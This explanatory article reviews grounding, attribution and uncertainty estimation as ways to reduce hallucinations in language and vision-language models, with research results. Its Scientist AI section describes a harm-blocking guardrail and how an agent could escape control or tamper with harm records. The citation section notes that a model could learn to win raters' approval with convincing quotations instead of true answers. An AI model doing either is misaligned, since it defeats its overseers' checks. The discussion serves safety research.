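# Grounding, attribution and uncertainty as ways to make AI models safer and more trustworthy

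## What do grounding, attribution and uncertainty mean?

Grounding, attribution and uncertainty estimation are methods for reducing, or at least exposing, hallucinations in AI language models. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's evidence does not support. Grounding ties a model's words to something outside them, such as an image or a document. Attribution links a statement to a source. Uncertainty estimation measures how likely an answer is to be wrong, so that the user gets a warning or the model declines to answer.

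### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the model converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and from the vectors of the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

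P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training sets these probabilities. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two later stages, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses and on human rankings of its answers.

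No step in producing an answer checks a sentence against the world. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15. These probabilities reflect how such sentences tend to continue, and a model that picks words at random according to them will sometimes print "Sydney". Models can also make mistakes because they receive text as tokens, which are often chunks of words, rather than as letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1, but models of this kind receive the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model that first spelled the word out counted correctly.

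A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the usual design. Software cuts the image into small patches. A neural network called the encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a smaller network, the projector, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model still predicts one token at a time, but each probability now depends on the image as well as the typed question.

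An image can lose detail before it reaches the encoder. Vohra and Xu (2026) measured what current services do to large photographs in *Know When to Zoom*. Newer Claude models receive images at no more than 2,576 pixels on the long side, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000 by 6000 drone photo arrives about 6 pixels wide. Gemini turns any image into at most 280 to 2,240 tokens, depending on a setting. For the two OpenAI models they tested, the default setting keeps images at full size but rejects very large ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half of the printed codes on a small test image when the letters were 4.2 pixels tall, but on an 8000-pixel canvas the letters had to be 12 pixels tall for it to read half.

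When part of an image is unreadable, the model can still rely on its language prior, which is what it expects from text statistics alone. The prior is often useful. Tang and Shin point out that "Calories" nearly always follows "Nutrition Facts", and that a model can recover the word "Dosage" on a blurred medicine bottle even if the D and the g are unrecognisable. But *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of text recognition on historical Uruguayan documents, warns that relying on the prior may become a liability on badly degraded pages. A missing digit in a dose is much harder to infer than a missing letter in a word, because spelling limits which letters fit.

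### Two kinds of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support, even a true one. As language models grew more capable, the term also came to cover fluent content that is factually wrong.

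Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness errors, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, uses the same division. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the world. In one of their examples, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone; in another, a model says the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with material that the user or the system supplied. For example, a model is given a passage that places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but its summary places the origin in mountain ranges. Huang and colleagues also count an answer as a faithfulness hallucination if it ignores its instructions or contradicts its own reasoning, as when a model reaches 2x = 8 and concludes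 that x = 3. For a vision-language model, the image is part of the supplied material, so describing a dog that is not in the picture is a faithfulness error.

An answer can be true without being grounded in the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is true but contradicts the text. An answer can also be grounded but false, as when a model accurately summarizes a mistaken article.

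Usage varies more than this split suggests. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source document itself as the "fact", which removes the distinction. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should first specify a reference world (what is true for the purpose at hand), what part of it the model can observe, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Unless these are specified, a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no fixed meaning.

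Their follow-up benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), supports this. It gave models text descriptions of small grid worlds whose exact state is tracked by a program. GPT-5.5 answered 5.0% of all questions wrongly, but its error rate was 0.4% on questions about what was in view and 25.3% on those that required it to work out the result of an action.

### Grounding in the world, in an image, in a document

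Researchers use the term "grounding" loosely. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) found that language researchers use it for any link from text to data or to something other than text, while cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two speakers establish the shared knowledge they need to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses. Three uses are relevant to errors in a model's output.

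Grounding in the world connects words to the things they refer to, such as "Paris" to the city. The symbol grounding problem in philosophy is about this kind of grounding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that feeding a model images is neither necessary nor sufficient to achieve it. Grounding in an image is narrower and testable, and means that the image supports what the model writes about it. Grounding in a document means the same for a text or a database entry. Image and document grounding both target faithfulness, and they improve factuality only to the extent that the image or document is correct.

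### Attribution and retrieval

"Attribution" also has two meanings, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes. Suppose a model answers that the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the figure, such as a NASA fact sheet, whether or not the model processed it. The usual test is whether a reader could fairly write "according to this source, the diameter is 3,475 kilometres". A contributive attribution points to the training documents that led the model to produce the figure. Methods for finding these documents score every training document by its influence on the output.

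Both kinds of attribution fit one formal scheme. It takes a piece of the output, a collection of possible sources, and a function that scores how well each source fits the piece. Every source that scores above a cutoff counts as an attribution. The piece can be smaller than a sentence, since one sentence may hold several claims that each need a source. Changing the scoring function changes the kind of attribution, and the results can have little in common. Worledge and colleagues note that influence methods sometimes flag training documents whose content is irrelevant to the output. A supporting citation does little to explain why the model wrote what it did, so it gives a developer little help in correcting a wrong answer.

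Most systems that cite sources rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the prompt alongside the question. The language model then generates its answer token by token as usual, with the passages influencing the probability of each token. The model's parameters do not change, so an operator can update the collection without retraining the model. The model can base its answer on the passages and cite them, but it can also contradict them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the retrieved document states that Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, is fictional and has no capital, but the model still names "Freedstadt" as its capital.

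### Uncertainty, confidence and abstention

A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Better information, such as the right document or a sharper photograph, removes this kind of uncertainty. A model can also be uncertain because the question is ambiguous. "What is the population of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, so even a model with both correct figures would need the user to specify which one they meant.

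Confidence is a number that expresses how likely an answer is to be right. A model can state it in words, or software can compute it, for example from the token probabilities. It helps to check what the number refers to. When Vohra and Xu showed models codes far too small to read, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave high confidence on 98% of them, but their replies show they were confident that the code was unreadable.

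Calibration means that confidence matches how often answers are right. Kalai and colleagues use an old comparison with weather forecasting, in which a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had stated 70% confidence each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated but still wrong just as often. A user would know to expect 30 errors but not which answers were wrong, so good calibration does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

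If a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, the model can abstain when it is unsure, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions it still answers. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right when it answers them all. If it declines the 40 it is least sure about and gets 54 of the remaining 60 right, coverage falls from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on the answered questions rises from 70% to 90%. Wrong answers drop from 30 to 6, but the user also loses 16 correct answers. An error rate means little without the coverage, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors.

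### A blurred medicine label

A user photographs the label of Zelmarin, a medicine invented for this example, and asks for the maximum daily dose. The label reads "no more than 3 tablets in 24 hours", but the 3 is blurred and could be read as an 8. Suppose most medicine labels in the model's training text had an 8 there. A model that relies on its language prior answers "8 tablets", which is wrong for this medicine and not supported by the photograph.

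Researchers have studied related problems. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a systematic review, covers 91 studies. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on damaged identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. To score well, a model had to transcribe the legible characters and decline to read the illegible ones. The best general-purpose model of early 2025 averaged 35 out of 100, and a small model trained for the task reached 58. Current models behave better in at least one respect, since the seven that Vohra and Xu tested rarely claimed to have read a code that was far too small to make out. But those codes were random, so the models could not guess them from language patterns. On questions about real photographs in which the relevant detail was lost, Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases and Claude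 models in 5% to 9%.

An answer grounded in the image would be "The label limits the number of tablets in 24 hours, but I cannot read the digit." This leaves out the number, which can't be read from the image, but it also leaves the user without a dose. Being faithful to the label also doesn't protect the user if the pharmacy stuck on the wrong one or the manufacturer has since lowered the limit.

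An attributed answer might come from a system that retrieves the manufacturer's leaflet: "3 tablets in 24 hours, according to the Zelmarin 250 mg leaflet, section 3." The user can then check the number against the leaflet. But the source may not fit the case. If the box in the photograph holds 500 mg tablets, the leaflet is real and supports the sentence, but the advice allows twice the intended dose. Contributive attribution could instead trace the mistaken "8" to the labels of other medicines in the training data, which would interest the developer more than the patient.

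An uncertainty-aware answer might be "Probably 3, but it could be 8; please check before taking any." It could also include a question about whether the dose is for an adult or a child, since neither a sharper photograph nor the leaflet would resolve that ambiguity. But this approach misses confident mistakes. If the model's prior for 8 is strong enough, it gives 8 with 95% confidence and the user gets no warning. Even a well-calibrated model will be wrong on about one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence.

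## Why are they proposed as safety measures?

A false answer from a model can injure someone, such as a patient given the wrong dose, so fewer false answers would mean fewer injuries. Some researchers also argue that grounding in the world would give a model's words a meaning they otherwise lack, that citing sources would let people supervise models on questions people can't answer themselves, and that a model able to estimate its own risk of error could hold back before it causes harm.

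### Do a model's words refer to anything?

The worry that a computer's words might not be about anything is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese characters, so looking up one word only leads to others. Codebreakers can decipher ancient languages from text alone, but they already know another language and have experience of the world. Harnad proposes tying some basic words to perception. A learner forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, filters them down to the features that distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. The learner can then get the rest of the vocabulary from descriptions. For example, someone who can recognize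 horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" by being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might be able to learn the perceptual features. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, extended the argument to neural networks that learn only from text. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It does well at small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!"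 because similar messages got that reply before. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything outside the messages.

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) compare learning from internet text to learning a language from the radio. They propose five levels of experience, which extend beyond text to perception, physical action and social interaction. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches this view, describing text, like other symbols, as ungrounded.

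The octopus argument has held up less well as a prediction of what models can do. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that models often produced plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The argument also doesn't apply to most current chatbots. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, records of successful interactions, or datasets that label how pieces of text relate, and developers now train models on images and human feedback as well as plain text.

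Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some text-trained models already refer to things in the world. On their account, reference requires a causal chain from the thing to the system, and text provides one because the people who wrote it had interacted with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their statements are still about uranium because they learned the word through a chain of other speakers. Reference also requires that the system can misrepresent the world, which means its training must have given it the function of representing the world correctly. Training a model to predict the next token does not do this, because it only rewards matching the text. Training on human rankings of the model's answers can do it if the raters prefer true answers. By the same standard, CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, does not refer to anything even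 though it processes images, because nothing in its training rewards truth.

The uranium comparison is open to challenge because a person who has never seen uranium has at least seen rocks and metal, while a text-trained model has had no direct contact with anything. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. In his 1990 account, indirect grounding has to start from words that are directly grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a chain of testimony is enough for grounding.

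If Bender and Koller are right, a text-only model's good advice about bears reflects how people write about bears, and the model may fail in an emergency unlike anything in its training text. More text would not fix this, but perception or interaction might. Users would also tend to trust the model too much, because they would read meaning into its replies that isn't there, as the islander does with the octopus.

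If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, reference is fairly easy to get but does not make a model accurate. They point to prey animals, which often register a predator that isn't there because a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack. A model could likewise refer to Zelmarin and still give the wrong dose. People's words are grounded by anyone's standard, yet people still make mistakes and lie. So neither view gives a reason to expect grounding in the world to be enough to make a model truthful.

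### Making answers cheaper to check

When models are trained on human rankings, raters who can't check an answer reward whatever looks true to them. This becomes a bigger problem as models take on questions that the raters could not answer themselves. Attribution might help because checking a claim against a source is often much less work than establishing it from scratch.

Quotations let raters check a model's claims faster. Suppose a rater needs an hour to find out whether a drug interacts with grapefruit juice, but two minutes to read a quoted passage from the manufacturer's leaflet. In an eight-hour day, the rater can check 240 such claims with quotations and 8 without. The rater does not need to know any pharmacology, and developers can use the verdicts to train the model. OpenAI and DeepMind applied this reasoning in WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022), respectively, two early systems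 that supported their answers with quotations.

The argument assumes that the checker opens the source, understands it and notices when it doesn't support the claim. A layperson can confirm that a medicine leaflet forbids grapefruit juice. It takes more training to see that a study in mice does not support a claim about patients, or that a very rare side effect is still very rare after a 50% increase. If the checker credits an answer just for having a citation, the citation makes supervision worse.

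It also assumes that the source is correct and representative. If one trial of a drug found a benefit and nine found none, a model that cites the favorable trial passes the check, since the trial exists and supports the sentence. To catch the problem, the rater would have to search for the other nine, which is the work the citation was meant to save. Claims such as "no study has found serious side effects" are also hard to check this way, because no single passage can establish them. The source must also be independent of the model, since a web page that another AI system wrote from the same mistaken text adds no evidence.

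Training a model on the checkers' verdicts can also make the check less reliable. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 true and 20 false, and the checkers accept all the true ones and 5 of the false ones. About 6% of the 85 accepted answers are false. If training then teaches the model to find more convincing quotations but not to give more true answers, the checkers might accept 10 of the 20 false ones. The acceptance rate would rise from 85% to 90%, which looks like progress, but about 11% of the accepted answers would be false.

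The Generative AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, suggests that organizations verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs, both before release and during use. It lists this measure for a more modest purpose, addressing the risk of "confabulation", its term for hallucination.

### Holding back when the risk is too high

Uncertainty estimates allow a simple rule for deciding when to act. If p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of the harm and B is the benefit of acting, the system should act only if

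p × C < B

and otherwise defer, which could mean asking a person, looking for more information or doing nothing.

In the Zelmarin example, suppose an immediate answer saves the patient a call to the pharmacist, worth $10, and a wrong dose does $2,000 of damage on average. The rule allows an answer only if the chance of error is below 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. A model that is 95% confident in its answer has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, so it should send the patient to the pharmacist. The same confidence would be enough to recommend a film, where a mistake might cost $5 and the expected cost is 25 cents.

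The rule works only if the model's probability is accurate. If the model gives a probability of 99.9% but is right 95% of the time, it calculates an expected cost of $2 and answers, when the patient's actual expected cost is $100. Checking such high confidence takes a lot of data. Even if a model made no mistakes, it would take about 600 independent test answers to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that its error rate was below 0.5%. The test questions would also have to resemble the ones patients will ask.

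Someone also has to put a value on the harm. If a death is valued at $10 million, the threshold drops to one in a million, and a system that can't show its risk is that low will never answer. Deferring can also cause harm, particularly if the pharmacy is closed and the patient needs the medicine tonight. The rule only addresses unintended errors, since a system that was trying to cause harm would have no reason to follow it.

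### Scientist AI and the Bayesian oracle

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) build a much more ambitious proposal on the same idea. They fear that AI agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals, could escape human control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Before an agent carried out an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to develop this approach.

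The proposal also includes oversight, in which the system would summarize its reasons and a person or another AI could ask it to justify each step, much as scientists do when they review each other's work. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, such as elections, the system could make them about an imagined world in which it does not exist.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) supplies the mathematics for the blocking step. It considers several theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Each theory gives an estimate of the risk. If the estimates are averaged, low estimates from wrong theories can hide a disaster that the right theory predicts. The highest estimate can't understate the true risk, because it is at least as high as the right theory's estimate.

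In practice some theories are more plausible than others. Bayes' rule sets the plausibility of each one after the data come in:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how plausible the theory was at the start, and the second is how well it predicted the data. Suppose three theories remain, and they disagree about a proposed action:

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm if true |
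|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.2%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would allow the action, although the real risk is 50% if C is true. The paper's cautious alternative is to take the theory with the largest product of plausibility and harm, here C, and use its estimate of 50%. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data, an estimate chosen this way is at least as high as the true risk. However, the proof requires every observation to be an independent sample from the same unchanging process, and it does not establish how much data is enough.

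An agent's own actions change what it observes, so they also prove a bound that does not need independent samples. It ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk among the theories it has kept:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the kept theories

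With α = 0.2, the guardrail drops theory C and bounds the risk at 2%, but with α = 0.05 it keeps C and the bound rises to 50%. The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. If that prior is one in a thousand and the designer wants 95% assurance, α must be below 0.00005. At that setting the guardrail keeps even very implausible theories, and a single one that overstates the danger can block a harmless action. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory is not among the candidates.

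Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game. In each round an agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possible patterns of ten binary digits. The game ended in an "explosion" if a reward went above a set limit, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, guardrails with α near 0 blocked almost everything, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1 they rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values of α between these extremes, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, and at some settings it had both more explosions and lower rewards. The theoretical guarantee therefore gave no clear practical advantage, even in a game simple enough for the calculation to be feasible.

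The game also shows how small risks add up. Even a guardrail that used the true pattern allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. An agent that takes thousands of actions may therefore need a much stricter limit on the risk of each one.

The main practical objection is that nobody can do this calculation exactly for the real world. A computer can go through 1,024 patterns one by one, but not every theory of how people, markets and machines behave. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate the plausibilities. The 2025 paper argues that the training objective has a single correct solution, so more computing power should bring the network closer to it. But an operator still wouldn't know how far off the network is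 today, and the proven bound applies only to the exact plausibilities. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems, along with how designers could make sure that an agent has not learned to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Defining harm raises another problem because the system learns about harm from records. As long as the records are accurate, the theory "this action causes harm" makes the same predictions as "this action causes someone to record harm". But an agent that tampered with the records could cause harm without any being recorded. Bengio and colleagues point out that a guardrail with a small enough α continues to consider both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

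## Does training on images make a model's text more truthful?

If words get their meaning from perception, a model that has learned from pictures might answer text-only questions better. For example, seeing photographs of bears and sticks might help it give better advice on fending off a bear. Researchers can test this by asking a language model text-only questions before and after vision training and comparing its answers. This test does not measure whether the model describes images correctly.

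### The 2023 test

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sight Beyond Text*, ran the most direct test. They applied visual instruction tuning to six open language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. This method turns a text-only model into a vision-language model by training it on instructions about images, paired with good responses. They first trained only the projector between the image encoder and the language model, using 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on 80,000 examples, including conversations about an image, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. For this second stage they tried both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the language model's parameters, and LoRA, which leaves them fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

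Before testing, they removed the image encoder and the projector, so the models worked on text alone. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. The other, Ethics, measures knowledge of basic moral concepts. For comparison they used LLaMA2-chat 7B, which Meta had trained on over a million human-annotated examples. The scores, in percent, were:

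| Model | Ethics | TruthfulQA: choosing the one true answer | TruthfulQA: probability given to true answers | TruthfulQA: written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.8 | 25.2 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B, images, full fine-tuning | 65.4 | 27.8 | 40.2 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA2 7B, images, LoRA | 46.1 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| LLaMA2-chat 7B | 58.5 | 29.5 | 44.6 | 43.3 |

Tu and colleagues report that visual instruction tuning beat LLaMA2-chat on both Ethics and TruthfulQA, but no single model did so on both. The fully fine-tuned model scored higher than LLaMA2-chat on Ethics but lower on TruthfulQA. The LoRA model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA but 12 points lower on Ethics. Both models scored lower than LLaMA2-chat on written answers, the format closest to how people use a chatbot, although that scoring is crude because it measures word overlap with reference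 answers.

Models already trained to follow instructions gained less and often got worse. Vicuna, a chat model built on the original LLaMA, dropped from 45.4% to 29.3% on written answers and from 66.6% to 60.4% on Ethics. Full fine-tuning raised LLaMA2-chat's Ethics score to 65.2% but cut its written-answer score to 35.5%, while LoRA barely changed either score. After full fine-tuning, Vicuna and the original LLaMA had almost the same TruthfulQA scores, which suggests the new data overwrote most of what Vicuna had learned from its chat training.

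Full fine-tuning also damaged other skills. The original LLaMA fell from 75.1% to 47.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which random guessing would score about 50%. With LoRA, the average loss across five benchmarks of this kind was only 0.17 points.

### Did the images or the text cause the gain?

Tu and colleagues also trained LLaMA2 models on the text of the same instructions without the pictures. These models did nearly as well as those trained with the pictures, which scored about 2.5 percentage points higher on average, so Tu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the quality of the instructions. Of the types of text in the instructions, conversations raised Ethics scores the most, while descriptions and reasoning questions did more to raise TruthfulQA scores.

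This weakens the case for grounding. If the models had become more truthful by connecting words to images, removing the pictures should have removed most of the gain. A simpler explanation is that the base LLaMA2 had little training in answering questions, and 80,000 good examples provided some. Tu and colleagues reply that the text still matters because it describes real images. But then the grounding comes from other people's descriptions, which a developer could use without showing the model any images.

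To separate the two causes, a researcher could train three copies of one model on identical text, in the same order and for the same number of steps. The first copy would also get the matching images, the second no images, and the third images from other examples. Suppose the model scores 39% on TruthfulQA before training, 44% after training with no images or mismatched ones, and 46% after training with matching ones. The text would then account for five of the seven points gained, and the content of the images for two. The researcher would also have to repeat the training several times, because a two-point gap can arise by chance.

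In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on a larger scale. They trained pairs of models from scratch on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of mixed text and images. One model in each pair received the images. For the other, they replaced every piece of every image with the same blank vector and changed nothing else. In the largest pair, which used 3 billion parameters at a time, the model with images averaged 46.33% on 15 text benchmarks, compared with 45.75% for the model without them.

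Two of these benchmarks test factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, the model trained with images scored 57.92% and the model trained without them scored 56.67%. On Natural Questions, they scored 23.63% and 23.68%. These gaps are weak evidence of a difference, because scores moved by more than that during training. At the previous checkpoint, the model trained without images was ahead on Natural Questions, 24.18% to 21.55%.

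Training on images did help with spatial reasoning, even though the test questions were entirely in text. The model trained with images averaged 44.25% on 15 spatial benchmarks, against 39.87% for the one trained without them. In one problem, the models had to list the moves for stacking ten blocks in a given order. The model trained with images gave a complete, valid plan in all four attempts, and the other failed every time. This supports part of what Bisk and other advocates of grounding expected, since images taught the model something about space that it could use in text. But better spatial reasoning does not make a model less likely to repeat common misconceptions.

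Wu and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test them on TruthfulQA. Their largest model is small by current standards, and no comparable controlled experiment on a frontier model is known. It is therefore unknown whether training on images makes the text of the strongest current models more truthful.

The text that accompanies images can also explain drops in language performance. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on 50 billion tokens of language data plus up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data. Language scores fell slightly as the share of image data grew, which the paper attributes largely to the different kind of text in image datasets. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) found that models trained on little data had lower grammar scores after training with images. Its controls without images suggest that changes in the language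 data and how it was presented played a major part. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) concludes that visual data itself does not degrade language modelling.

### When do images help a model learn words?

Images seem to help most when a model has little text to learn from. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained small models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned images, or up to 50 million tokens of text. Some models learned only from the captions. Others learned each word of a caption separately, as a label for the image, without the surrounding words as clues. A third group learned from the image and the full caption together.

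One test checked whether a model's vectors for two words were similar when people judged the words to be related. Another checked whether the vectors held facts such as that apples are edible. On small datasets, the models that matched single words to images beat the caption-only models on both tests. At 50 million tokens, the caption-only models did as well or better. They were also better at recognizing parts of speech and relations such as synonyms and antonyms.

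The images mainly helped with concrete words. For verbs, the image-and-word models did worse than the caption-only models, perhaps because a still photograph shows little of an action. Giving the models full captions as well as images helped little. One design behaved almost like a caption-only model, and another did worse than when it learned single words. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that current training methods fail to combine visual and textual information well, so better methods or video might make visual training more useful.

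*Language with Vision* (2022) also found that visual grounding improved word vectors learned from small collections of text. But even the largest dataset in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments was tiny by current standards. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 times as much plain text, and at that scale images made almost no difference to how well their models predicted text. A child hears only around a million sentences in the first three years, so vision could matter much more to children than to large models. Yet Zhuang and colleagues note that adults blind from birth have rich knowledge of visual words.

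### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Text-only models can catch up with models trained on images, possibly because large models of both kinds come to represent things in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Researchers can compare which pictures or sentences two models place close together, even though the individual numbers in the models' vectors aren't comparable. Suppose a language model places a description of a horse nearest to descriptions of a donkey, a zebra and a cow, and a vision model places a photo of the horse nearest to photos of a donkey, a zebra and a deer. The models share two of the horse's three nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that such distances become more similar between vision and language models as the models get larger.

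If both kinds of model recover the same structure, a large enough language model would already have learned from text much of what images could teach it, so adding images would help little. But the convergence might be only partial, and photographs contain details that people rarely write down. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit for spatial reasoning did not shrink steadily as models got larger. It was about 1.2 points for their second-largest model and 4.4 for the largest.

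The evidence for convergence is also in dispute. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that some of the measured agreement may reflect chance correlations, which larger models leave more room for. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers measure similarity by shared neighbours. Even full convergence would not guarantee truthful answers, because a language model could group animals exactly as a vision model does and still write that bats are blind.

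### Accuracy before and after vision training

Most comparisons of finished models do not control for the text that accompanies the images, but they do show mixed results when developers add vision to a language model. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* and found more evidence of harm to text-only performance than of benefit. The vision-language model FLAVA gained about 8 points on a set of language tasks, while Molmo scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than the language model it was built on. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that Llama3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most language datasets after visual instruction tuning, with especially large drops on mathematics and science questions.

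Developers can reduce such losses by continuing to train on plain text. According to *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025), the teams behind the vision-language models NVLM and InternVL 2.5 mixed good text-only data into the visual training, which improved both the models' text and their performance on images.

In their own experiment, Qin and colleagues compared seven language models with vision-trained versions of the same models, and six of the vision-trained versions did better. Each question came with a written description of a scene and required the model to know what category something belongs to, for example that a dog in the scene is also an animal. To get credit, a model had to answer yes to the correct question and no to four variants that named the wrong thing.

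However, on simple questions of the form "Is it true that a cat is an animal?", the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Vision training had also barely changed how the models arranged categories internally. Qin and colleagues conclude that it helped the models apply knowledge they already had. The advantage was largest for categories whose members look alike, which hints that the images contributed, but the training also included new text that could have helped.

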